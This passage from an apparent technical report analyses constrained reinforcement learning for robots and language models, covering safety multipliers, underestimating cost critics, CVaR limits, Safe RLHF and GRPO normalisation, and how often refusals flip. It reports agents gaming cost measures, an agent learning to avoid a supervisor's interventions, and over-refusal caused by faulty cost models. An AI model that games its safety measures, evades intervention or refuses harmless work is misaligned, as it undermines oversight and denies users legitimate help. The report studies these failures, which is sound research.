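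A safety multiplier can also give an agent an incentive to end the episode early. If a robot can't avoid some cost on each step and the multiplier is high enough, every further step has a negative score, and ending the episode stops the losses. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that a general class of agents seeks termination when rewards are negative and avoids it when they are positive.

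When rewards are positive, ending an episode early can make an agent overcautious. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a robot whose human supervisor could stop it, which ended the episode. Even with no penalty for being stopped, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, because each one cut off all later reward, and its success rate collapsed. The agent hid no harm, but it was trained on a poor measure. The remedy was to end the episode but still count the estimated value of what would have followed.

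*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends an episode whenever the agent breaks a constraint. That deters violations only if the agent expects a positive score from the rest of the episode. Early endings also make low costs hard to interpret. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on a hopping robot, PPO with a multiplier had an average cost of only 7.5, but it earned 517, compared with 2,877 for their own method. The robot may have moved slowly or fallen over early, and episode lengths would help show which.

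### Cost estimates that are too low

Many algorithms train the policy towards actions that a safety critic estimates to have a low cost. This favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. Suppose two routes each cost 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The lower estimate is 4 three times in four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.5. With ten such routes, the lowest estimate is almost always 4.

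Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the bias can accumulate because the critic learns partly from its own estimates for later steps. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.05 at every step could add up to about 5. They tested SAC with a multiplier, an algorithm that reuses old data, and found that its critic severely underestimated costs and its policy often broke the limit.

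This counts as boundary gaming if the critic's estimate sets the multiplier, because the policy can then meet the limit as measured while actually breaking it, and the multiplier may fall when it should rise. If real episode costs set the multiplier, the violation appears in the logs, and the policy has exploited the critic's errors without satisfying the measured limit.

Gao and colleagues found the same bias in CPO and in PID multiplier training. They compared the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 real episodes, and the estimates were consistently too low. Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost near places where the agent has recently been unsafe:

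1. The algorithm stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed to fewer dimensions.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states. A stored state at distance l contributes 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost is the square root of the sum.
3. It trains the critic on the real cost plus β times the extra cost. The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the sampled cost and falls when it is above.

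Before rescaling, ten stored states add a cost of 3.2 if they match the new state exactly, 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1 from it, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The extra cost is therefore concentrated near known danger.

The main tests covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits. Each method had six runs of 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. On the running tasks, MICE never violated the average limit during training. On the navigation tasks, it violated the limit less than the comparison methods, including PID control, and earned similar or higher reward. The paper shows violations as curves and gives no totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. It also describes the plotted costs as discounted. If so, at the stated discount of 0.99, a policy could be unsafe on almost a quarter of its steps and still appear to be within the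 limit.

The most informative test replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the placement of the caution matters as well as the amount. One weakness is that β is also multiplied by the discount factor raised to the number of updates, so the correction fades during training. The fading helps the convergence proof, which assumes that the critic is a lookup table, but a neural network's errors may not fade at the same rate.

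### Harm that the cost leaves out

A cost function can also fail to measure the harm it stands for. In the running tasks, each step above the speed limit costs 1, however fast the robot is going. Suppose the limit is 1 metre per second, the robot can reach 3, and 25 unsafe steps are allowed. Running at 3 on those steps would gain 200 times as much distance beyond what the limit allows as running at 1.01, for the same cost. Training would favour the faster run if the robot could manage it, which would be exploitation. A count of unsafe steps can't show whether robots do this.

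*Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents in Atari's *Road Runner* that learned to gain from the harm itself, deliberately losing a life so that they could replay an easy level for more points. The paper warns that an agent may find ways of dying that a blocker trained on earlier deaths doesn't recognise.

If the cost function doesn't measure a harm, no calculation on the recorded costs can recover it, so the designer has to improve the cost function. MICE, for example, stores only states with a measured cost.

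### Why a steadier multiplier doesn't help

All three terms of the PID rule depend on the measured average cost. If every batch contains nine episodes at 0 and one at 250, the average equals the limit of 25, so the excess and the trend are zero and the accumulated sum stays constant. The multiplier therefore stays steady even though one episode in ten is a disaster. In a batch of 13 episodes, one disaster gives an average of only about 19, so the ordinary rule would lower the penalty. The smoothing that engineers add to reduce noise spreads the disaster's effect over even more updates.

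Damping brings the measured cost to its limit without swings, but it can't restore costs that discounting, an early ending, a biased critic or a badly chosen cost function has removed. It does reduce the cancellation between training rounds that Müller and colleagues describe, because the swings cause it.

Experiments support this. Gao and colleagues found that costs were underestimated under PID control. Tetteh and Fleming's method used a fixed multiplier, which cannot oscillate, yet the worst tenth of its episodes on four navigation tasks had average costs between 204 and 468.

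### Limits on the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR_α) is the average cost of the worst episodes, where α is the fraction of episodes the designer chooses to include. With ten episodes and α = 0.1, only the worst one counts. The table compares this measure with two others for a limit of 25.

| Episode costs | Average | Share over 25 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 20, half at 30 | 25 | 50% | 30 |
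| Nine in ten at 0, one at 250 | 25 | 10% | 250 |
| 99 in 100 at 0, one at 250 | 2.5 | 1% | 25 |

A CVaR limit of 25 rules out the policy that has a disaster in one of every ten episodes, but allows one that has a disaster in one of every hundred. A smaller α would catch the rarer disaster, but estimating CVaR would then take more episodes. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that methods with limits on CVaR had fewer violations than methods with limits on the average, and warns that sample estimates of CVaR can be inaccurate when the state has many dimensions.

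A probability limit restricts the share of episodes that go over a threshold. If the designer allows 10% of episodes to go over 25 collisions, a robot with one disastrous episode in ten meets the limit, but a robot whose episodes vary harmlessly between 20 and 30 collisions does not. Once an episode passes 25, more collisions don't affect the measure, so an agent could exploit the limit by concentrating its harm in a few terrible episodes.

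Tetteh and Fleming tried stricter limits, including CVaR limits, in 38 training runs on Point's goal and button tasks. Reward fell to almost nothing, while the worst tenth of episodes stayed far above 25. With running robots, their CVaR method kept the worst tenth within the limit in every run for three of the four robots. But the limit also held for the two robots on which they replaced CVaR with a plain average. They suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled when a robot can often be both safe and productive. On the button task, only 7% of their method's episodes were within the limit.

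### Tracking the remaining budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the policy its remaining safety budget as an extra input. The budget z starts at 1 and changes by

z_next = z − c/d,

where c is the step's cost and d is the limit. With a limit of 25, a robot that has had 20 unsafe steps has a fifth of its budget left and can learn to be more careful. When z falls below zero, a penalty replaces the task reward. Clean episodes can't pay for a disastrous one, because each episode has its own budget. Sootla and colleagues aim to satisfy the limit with probability 1, and the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

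In OmniSafe's case study, PPO with Sauté had less extreme costs, although the developers had removed outliers. Tetteh and Fleming tried four settings of the same idea on Point's goal task, and none made the worst episodes safe.

If the penalty is constant, then after the 26th unsafe step the robot receives the same penalty on every remaining step, whether it takes 27 unsafe steps in total or 250. It then has no incentive to avoid further unsafe steps, and it gains by ending the episode early. A penalty that grows with the number of unsafe steps over the limit would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

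### Limits in every state

When a limit applies in every state, an agent can't offset violations in some states with safe behavior in others. ALaM enforces this kind of limit by learning a separate multiplier for each state. But these limits rely on a learned estimate of which states are safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this estimate can get worse as the policy gets safer, because there are fewer violations to learn from. In most of their tests, violations fell below 1% of the stored data, and the safety cost kept spiking late in training.

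They therefore trained a second policy to break the constraint while staying close to the first. It produced about ten times as many unsafe examples in most tasks. The first policy ended with almost no violations and competitive rewards, including on Point's goal task. Because costs can't be negative, an average below 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth averages below 25. The failures on the goal task in Tetteh and Fleming's tests may therefore be due to the methods they tried rather than the task.

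The method is meant for simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage. It also gives less weight to violations that are further in the future. A state's danger score is the average of γ^N, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps until the first violation, and scores up to 0.1 count as safe. With γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a violation 230 steps later would count as safe.

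### Leaving a safety margin

The simplest way to add a margin is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming found that this made the worst episodes safe for some running robots, though they ran each setting only once. If a policy met a training limit of 2.5, its CVaR would be guaranteed to be at most 25, but it could lose a lot of reward.

A margin can also depend on how uncertain the cost estimate is. Wu and colleagues train several critics and use the average of their estimates plus k times the standard deviation. If three critics estimate 20, 24 and 28, the average is 24 and the standard deviation is about 3.3. With k = 2, the combined estimate is 30.5, so the policy counts as over a limit of 25. This margin reduced violations but ruled out some good policies, so they added a squared penalty to steady training and bring the critics' estimates closer together.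 Closer estimates shrink the margin, but critics trained on the same data can all produce the same wrong estimate.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) instead discard the lowest of the critics' cost predictions and limit how far the agent explores when the predicted cost is high. They acknowledge that this doesn't control costs effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately overestimate costs to guarantee that the agent never violates the constraint in any episode of learning, but only in problems small enough to list every state and action.

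## What happens when language models are trained under constraints

Developers can train a language model under a cost limit much as they would train a robot, with the prompt in place of the robot's surroundings and the response in place of its actions. They train two more networks to score each response, because no sensor can measure how often it does harm. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model scores harmfulness. Both learn from people's comparisons of pairs of responses. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' scores. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points to 95%.

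A further term holds the model near its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and training subtracts β times this divergence from the reward. Without it, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward and cost models misjudge. The full objective is

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) − β·KL(π, π_start).

For a fixed multiplier, this problem has a known solution. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write the optimal probability of a response y as proportional to

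π_start(y) · exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β),

where r and c are its reward and cost. Suppose the starting model gives two responses to a prompt equally often. The detailed response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5 they remain equally likely, and the average cost is 0. With β = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.6 cuts the share of detailed responses to 12%, and a multiplier of 0.4 raises it to 88%. With β = 1, the same multipliers give 45% and 55%.

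The KL penalty therefore removes the tie between the delivery robot's routes at a penalty of 2/3. It should also damp the swings during training. In the toy model, the swings died out once extra boldness brought diminishing returns. The KL penalty has a similar effect near the starting model, because each further step away adds a larger penalty than the last. This may make language models oscillate less than the Safety Gym robots did, although a small β provides little damping.

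### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a model on people's preferences. It first proposes a limit on how harmful each response can be. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every response, the paper limits the average harmfulness instead.

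The cost model learns to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, unlike Safety Gym's counts of unsafe steps, which can't be negative. Very harmless responses can therefore offset harmful ones. If the limit on the average score is −3, nine responses at −4 and one at 6 meet it exactly, even though the tenth is very harmful.

The multiplier's update also differs from the ordinary one. In this report's notation it is

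ln λ_next = ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where α is the learning rate. The trainer adjusts the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive without a floor, and the extra factor of λ comes from differentiating with respect to that logarithm. The table shows one update with α = 0.04 and an average cost 1 point over the limit.

| λ before | λ after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.041 | 0.041 |
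| 5 | 6.107 | 1.107 |

The ordinary rule would add 0.04 in every row. Under this rule, a multiplier ten times as large rises by about 110 times as much. If the excess stayed at 1, the multiplier would take 13 updates to go from 1 to 2 and only 14 more to pass 100. It also falls more slowly as it shrinks. With cost 1 point below the limit, it takes about 20 updates to fall from 5 to 1 and about 225 more to reach 0.1. After a long harmless stretch, the multiplier is slow to respond to new harm, because with an excess of 1 it would need about 225 updates to get back to 1.

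In the toy model, this rule leaves the swings undamped and makes their speed depend on the task. If the reward's pull is five times as strong, so that the balancing multiplier is 5 instead of 1, small swings run five times as fast. With α = 0.01, a cycle then takes about 13 updates instead of 63. A learning rate tuned on one task could therefore produce much faster swings on another. Dai and colleagues also use a moving average of recent costs, which adds some delay.

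Like Stooke and colleagues, they divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the size of the policy's updates steady. They arrange the KL terms so that this division doesn't weaken the pull towards the starting model when the multiplier λ is large.

The experiments put Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), through three rounds of training. In each round, crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the new rankings were used to train the reward and cost models. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On evaluation prompts, many designed to draw out harm, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

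That can't all be due to the multiplier, since the later rounds also had new prompts from researchers who had attacked the previous model. The comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with multiples of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest multiples traded harmlessness for helpfulness, and the three highest did the reverse. The middle values, 1 and 2, did better but still improved the model less than the moving multiplier did, as judged by GPT-4. Spoor and colleagues had found a similar advantage with simulated robots on two of their four tasks.

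Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier and the smoothed cost during the first round to show that the multiplier is smaller when the model is within its limit, which is how the loop should behave.

### A multiplier that rises and falls in 20 steps

Du and colleagues apply a multiplier to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of responses without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the optimal policy, so reward scores can be calculated by comparing the tuned model's probabilities with the starting model's. If training has raised the probability of one response by a larger factor than that of another, the first must have had the higher reward.

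Their method first trains a model with DPO on helpfulness comparisons, then a second on harmlessness comparisons. The second stage uses the first model to supply the missing reward scores and λ to set the weight on cost. This requires two trained models, while Safe RLHF requires three. The convergence proof assumes that some policy stays strictly inside the limit. They consider this reasonable because a model could refuse harmful questions, and such a model would serve the same purpose as the parked robot. The proof applies to a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training, so it has the same weakness as the average guarantees for robots.

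Most of their models used a fixed multiplier λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4. For the adaptive version, they trained the λ = 2 model for 20 more steps, using an existing cost model to score its responses. The multiplier rose while cost was above the limit and fell after cost dropped below it. One rise and one fall could be the start of an oscillation or a single overshoot before settling, and 20 steps are too few to tell which.

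The results were also very sensitive to the limit.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised helpfulness by 5.7 points. A loop that had settled seems unlikely to respond so strongly to such a small change. The runs may have stopped while the model was still changing quickly, or repeated runs may differ by that much.

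It is hard to say how much the adaptive multiplier helped. Du and colleagues report that it significantly improved on the λ = 2 model. But another table in their paper, which uses the same scoring models and test dataset, gives the fixed λ = 3 model a harmlessness score of 10.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.1. Both are far better than the adaptive model's scores at 1.495, the limit they chose.

### How normalisation can override the multipliers

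A language model's training can also distort the multipliers before they affect the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

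Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show what goes wrong if the trainer combines reward and costs into one score and then normalises it. Write σ_j for the spread of reward or cost j within the group and σ_S for the spread of the combined score. The real weight on component j is then

λ_j σ_j / σ_S

instead of λ_j. Since σ_S depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them changes the weight on everything else.

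Suppose the reward and two costs are uncorrelated, and each has a spread of 1 and a weight of 1. Their combined score has a spread of √3, and dividing by that spread gives each a real weight of 0.58. If the trainer triples the first cost's multiplier, the combined spread becomes √11. The real weight on that cost rises only to 0.90, while the real weights on the reward and the other cost fall to 0.30.

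The distortion is worst when one component doesn't vary within the group. For example, suppose an agent never reaches its goal in four episodes and steps on lava 0, 1, 2 and 3 times. With a weight of 0.01 on lava, the combined scores are 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03. Normalisation turns these into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same values a weight of 1 would give, so a penalty the designer meant to be slight affects training as much as one with a weight of 1.

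Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. In the lava example, the results are a hundredth as large, as the designer intended. Raising one weight still means lowering others, because the method makes the weights add up to 1. Roy and colleagues (Girgis among them) had used the same approach for video-game characters. But the spread of the reward or a cost no longer affects its weight.

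They tested both versions with a small network in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which covered 20% of the squares, and keeping its battery above 10%. Each kind of violation was limited to 1%. When the trainer normalised the combined score, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The agent was safer than the limits required and learned the task less reliably. With separate normalisation, violation rates rose towards the limit and results varied less between runs.

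The lava example probably explains much of this. Early in training, few episodes reach the goal, so costs account for most of the variation within a group. A test with fixed weights fits this explanation. With the combined score, even a lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated steps onto lava, while with separate normalisation the effect grew gradually with the weight. The overcaution doesn't come from a multiplier that responds late, so adding PID terms to the multiplier's update would not remove it.

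### The same method in larger models

Girgis and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving at a time, writing the path as text. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel, each 99% of the time. Within those limits, training rewarded progress and comfort. The table gives results on difficult test scenes. A scene's overall score is zero if the car commits any serious violation. The synthetic scenes test whether the car can recover from a bad position.

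| Training | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, multipliers, combined score normalised | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
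| GRPO, multipliers, separate normalisation | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The fixed weights and the overall score both produced a car that made more progress but drove less safely. Using the overall score as the reward also means that if every path in a group breaks some rule, they all score zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from severe failures.

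Normalising the combined score caused the opposite failure from the one in the grid. The multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, but the car never met that limit during training, and its progress kept increasing for a long time even though the weight on progress was close to zero. The same arithmetic can explain this, because if all 16 paths in a group stay on the drivable area, or all leave it, that cost has no spread, and dividing by the remaining spread restores the reward to full strength. An engineer looking only at the multipliers would think that training was concentrating on safety.

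With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At about step 2,500, the car began causing more collisions. The multiplier for collisions rose sharply and the one for the drivable area fell. Girgis and colleagues present this as the method shifting weight to the constraint that needs enforcing. It could also be the start of a cycle between two competing constraints, but one shift isn't enough to show that.

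The last test used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training rewarded short answers, subject to limits on correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The correctness limit was higher for larger models because a small model might be unable to meet a strict one. Each of the last three columns gives the share of correct test answers and the average answer length in tokens (word fragments).

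| Model size | Required correctness | Combined score normalised | Separate normalisation | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 | 60.4%, 347 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 | 64.2%, 753 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 | 89.1%, 328 |

Separate normalisation gave more correct answers at every size. At 7 billion parameters, the version that normalised the combined score produced answers less than half as long but got many more of them wrong.

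No version reached its correctness limit on the test problems, although Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the limits in training. With separate normalisation, the shortfalls were about 4, 10 and 6 percentage points. The multiplier responds only to training data, so it stops driving improvement once the model gets enough of the training problems right. A steadier multiplier would not close this gap. The designer would need to check the limit against problems not used in training, or set the training limit above the level required.

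The weights add up to 1, so a limit that the model can't meet still takes weight away from everything else. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress may then stop completely. They suggest starting with easy limits and tightening them during training.

### Opposing rewards within one response

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning but give a safe final answer. When they combined both goals into one score, answer safety levelled off early while the reasoning became increasingly harmful, which made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately kept both under control.

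In that failure, one goal kept drifting steadily after the other had settled. Kim and Kumar do warn that training with competing goals can oscillate, and they average the weights of four runs to reduce the differences between checkpoints.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a broad class of such contests and tests its method on a language model with only 70 million parameters. The combined objective decreased during training, as it should. But the proof requires the objective to curve as the multiplier changes, so it does not cover a plain Lagrangian, which is linear in the multiplier. The algorithm takes many multiplier steps for each policy step, so without added curvature it could approach the bang-bang response.

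### The case for a fixed penalty

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue against using adaptive multipliers at all. They object that the multiplier needs tuning and makes training unstable, and that the guarantees hold only for an average over training. They consider it impossible to average the weights of a large model, although Kim and Kumar did average separate runs of a smaller one. The objection about guarantees applies to deep networks, but not to small problems where last-iterate proofs exist.

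Their alternative keeps λ fixed and applies the penalty only above the limit:

J(π) − λ max(0, J_C(π) − d).

The guarantee follows from the bound on rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a policy that breaks the limit can gain at most R_max over the best safe policy, so an optimal policy's penalty can't be larger than R_max. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, so that amount is at most R_max/λ. With rewards up to 10 and λ = 100, the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most 0.1.

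This applies to the best policy under the new objective, which training may not find. A fixed penalty can't wind up, but it brings back the abrupt switch at the limit that causes chattering. In the toy model with a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty of 2 makes the cost go up and down by 0.01 around the limit. With a penalty of 100, a cost of 1.005 drops to 0.015 in one update and then takes about 99 updates to climb back, so the agent is overcautious most of the time.

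Training algorithms for language models usually limit the size of each update, which should prevent such extreme drops. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty in practice and report that it keeps safety high. But the designer again chooses the penalty by hand, and the value that makes the guarantee tight can make training worse.

People compared responses to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, the new model won 54% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, the researchers' own cost model classified 14 of the new model's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's.

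These gains don't show that the fixed penalty is better, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model was faulty because it must give one of any two harmless responses a higher cost, and training on these comparisons can raise a harmless response's cost above zero. Six responses to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels to counteract them. Their replacement learns from the labels alone.

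Pandit and colleagues tested both cost models on 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF's own cost model passed 94, while the new one passed 786, and human experts agreed with the new one on 714. Dai and colleagues had reported that their cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly, so the fault may depend heavily on the prompts. Pandit and colleagues' examples include harmless responses that contain words such as "lockpick".

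If a cost model overestimates harm in this way during training, the measured average cost stays above the limit even though most responses are harmless. An adaptive multiplier therefore keeps rising and pushes the model towards refusing. With a fixed penalty, the error still makes the model overcautious, but the pressure to refuse doesn't grow.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the measured cost

An adaptive multiplier and a fixed penalty both depend on an average cost that the trainer estimates from a sample. A confidence bound makes allowance for the sampling error. For a large sample of n responses whose costs have a standard deviation of s, the true average is below

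measured average + 1.645 s/√n

with about 95% confidence. If s is 5, the allowance is 0.82 for 100 responses and 0.08 for 10,000. With a limit of 0, a trainer who sampled 100 responses would accept the model only if their average cost was −0.82 or lower.

This gives a definite test of the policy the developer intends to release, which an average over training does not. With small samples, however, the test rejects some models that are within the limit. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints on separate samples, and all are exactly at the edge of failing, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

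The bound also covers only the quantity the trainer measured. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, the measured average leaves it out, and a larger sample estimates that average more precisely but does not correct the omission.

### The KL coefficient as a second loop

The weight on the KL penalty can form a feedback loop of its own. Instead of fixing β, the trainer chooses a target for the KL divergence, raises β when the model has moved further than that and lowers it when the model is closer. One simple rule is

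β ← β(1 + 0.1e),

where e is the relative error, (KL − target)/target, restricted to between −0.2 and 0.2. Each update then changes β by at most 2%.

This is integral control again, applied to the logarithm of β, and it can suffer the same windup. Training begins with a divergence of zero, so β falls from the first update. If the model takes 100 updates to get near the target, β could fall to about 13% of its starting value. β would then be too small to keep the model from passing the target, and would need about another 100 updates to recover.

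An adaptive multiplier and an adaptive β can also work against each other. If the starting model is often harmful, a rising λ pushes the model away from its starting point until the divergence exceeds its target. β then rises and pulls the model back towards its original harmful behaviour, so cost and λ rise again. In the formula for the optimal policy, reward has a weight of 1/β and cost a weight of λ/β. If the model can't meet both limits, λ and β can both rise so that λ/β hardly changes while the weight on reward shrinks towards zero. The robot with incompatible minimum and maximum limits lost its reward signal in a similar way.

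A fixed β avoids this interaction. Dai and colleagues set it at 0.1, as did Du and colleagues, while Girgis and colleagues used 0.02 for driving and Kim and Kumar used 0.001. Their experiments show how a language model behaves with a constant pull towards its starting point. A developer who made β adaptive as well would have to tune both loops together.

### What is known about practice at large scale

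The largest models in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether a much larger model would oscillate. The question arises only if the developer uses an adaptive multiplier. Girgis and colleagues say that developers of large models commonly set the weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout training.

The published methods they and others discuss fit that description. Girgis and colleagues say that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training a model with AI feedback based on written principles, can be seen as balancing helpfulness and harmlessness, but that such methods typically reduce the goals to a single reward. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as an example of a method whose weights must be adjusted by hand. Both are second-hand accounts of older systems, so they are weak evidence about what the leading laboratories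 do now.

When the weights are fixed, the multiplier can't overshoot because it doesn't change. A poorly chosen weight can still make the model too cautious or not cautious enough, as happened with the seven fixed weights Dai and colleagues used, but this isn't oscillation.

Developers also create a slower feedback loop when they test a finished model, find that it refuses too much or too little, and change the weights or the training data for the next one. Safe RLHF had such a loop in addition to its multiplier. Between rounds, the researchers lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3, changed the mix of prompts and collected new attacks. If each correction responds to complaints about the last model and goes too far, successive versions could alternate between caution and compliance even if each training run is steady. Safe RLHF's three rounds are too few to show such a pattern, and both helpfulness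 and harmlessness improved over them.

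## Whether language models in use flip, freeze or exploit limits

After a language model is released, its weights usually stay fixed and no multiplier acts on it, so training oscillation can't occur. The model can still refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, refuse harmless requests, stop partway through a job, or break a rule to reach a target. These failures look like chattering, paralysis and boundary gaming in robots, but they may have different causes. Chattering, for example, requires each decision to affect the next.

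### Refusals that change between attempts

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token at random from a set of probabilities. The temperature controls how random the draws are, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. The seed fixes the sequence of random draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five seeds. A language model judge labelled each model's 20 responses to each prompt as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. For 32% of the prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's responses did not all get the same label.

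Llama 3.1 70B was the judge in that analysis. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the figure fell to 27.3%. The table gives the results from Claude's judgments for all four models.

| Model | Prompts that flipped, all 20 responses | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 | Share of responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
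| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

A prompt counts as flipped if even one of its 20 labels differs from the rest, so the flip rate rises with the number of attempts. If a model had a 2% chance of not refusing on each attempt, 33% of prompts would flip in 20 attempts and 10% in five. In the first Llama analysis, more than half of the prompts that flipped had at least 16 matching labels out of 20.

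The labels are uncertain. The judges agreed on 89.1% of two models' responses, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Merging partial compliance with one of the other labels lowered the four-model average from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on the label. The size of the result therefore depends on the judges and the scoring rule, but a substantial number of flips remain.

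Even at temperature zero, some prompts flipped. Rounding differences on the graphics chips are a likely reason, since Qwen 2.5 gave identical text for all five seeds on only 17.6% of prompts. At least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge, Claude, giving different labels to identical text.

Flips are most common where the right answer is unclear. On 89% of copyright prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels matched, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the self-harm prompts. This suggests that the model is near a decision boundary on copyright, where small random differences can change its response.

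### Why independent flips are not chattering

The delivery robot chattered at the edge of a marked-off area because it reversed whenever a move carried it across. Larsen's 20 responses were independent of one another. The model produced each from the same prompt without seeing the others, so their order doesn't affect the results.

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two independent responses differ with probability

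2p(1 − p),

which is at most 50%. The robot reversed at every reading, a rate of 100%. In a conversation, a switching rate well above 2p(1 − p) would suggest that each decision pushes the next one the other way. A rate well below it would suggest that decisions reinforce each other.

The remedies also differ, because hysteresis needs a previous decision and independent responses have none. A lower temperature or a majority vote can help instead. For Llama, one response matched the majority of all 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and a majority of ten matched it on 97.8%. Voting makes decisions more consistent but not necessarily correct. If a model answers a harmful prompt 60% of the time, it will almost always answer when the decision is made by a majority vote over many responses.

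### Conversations, where earlier answers feed back

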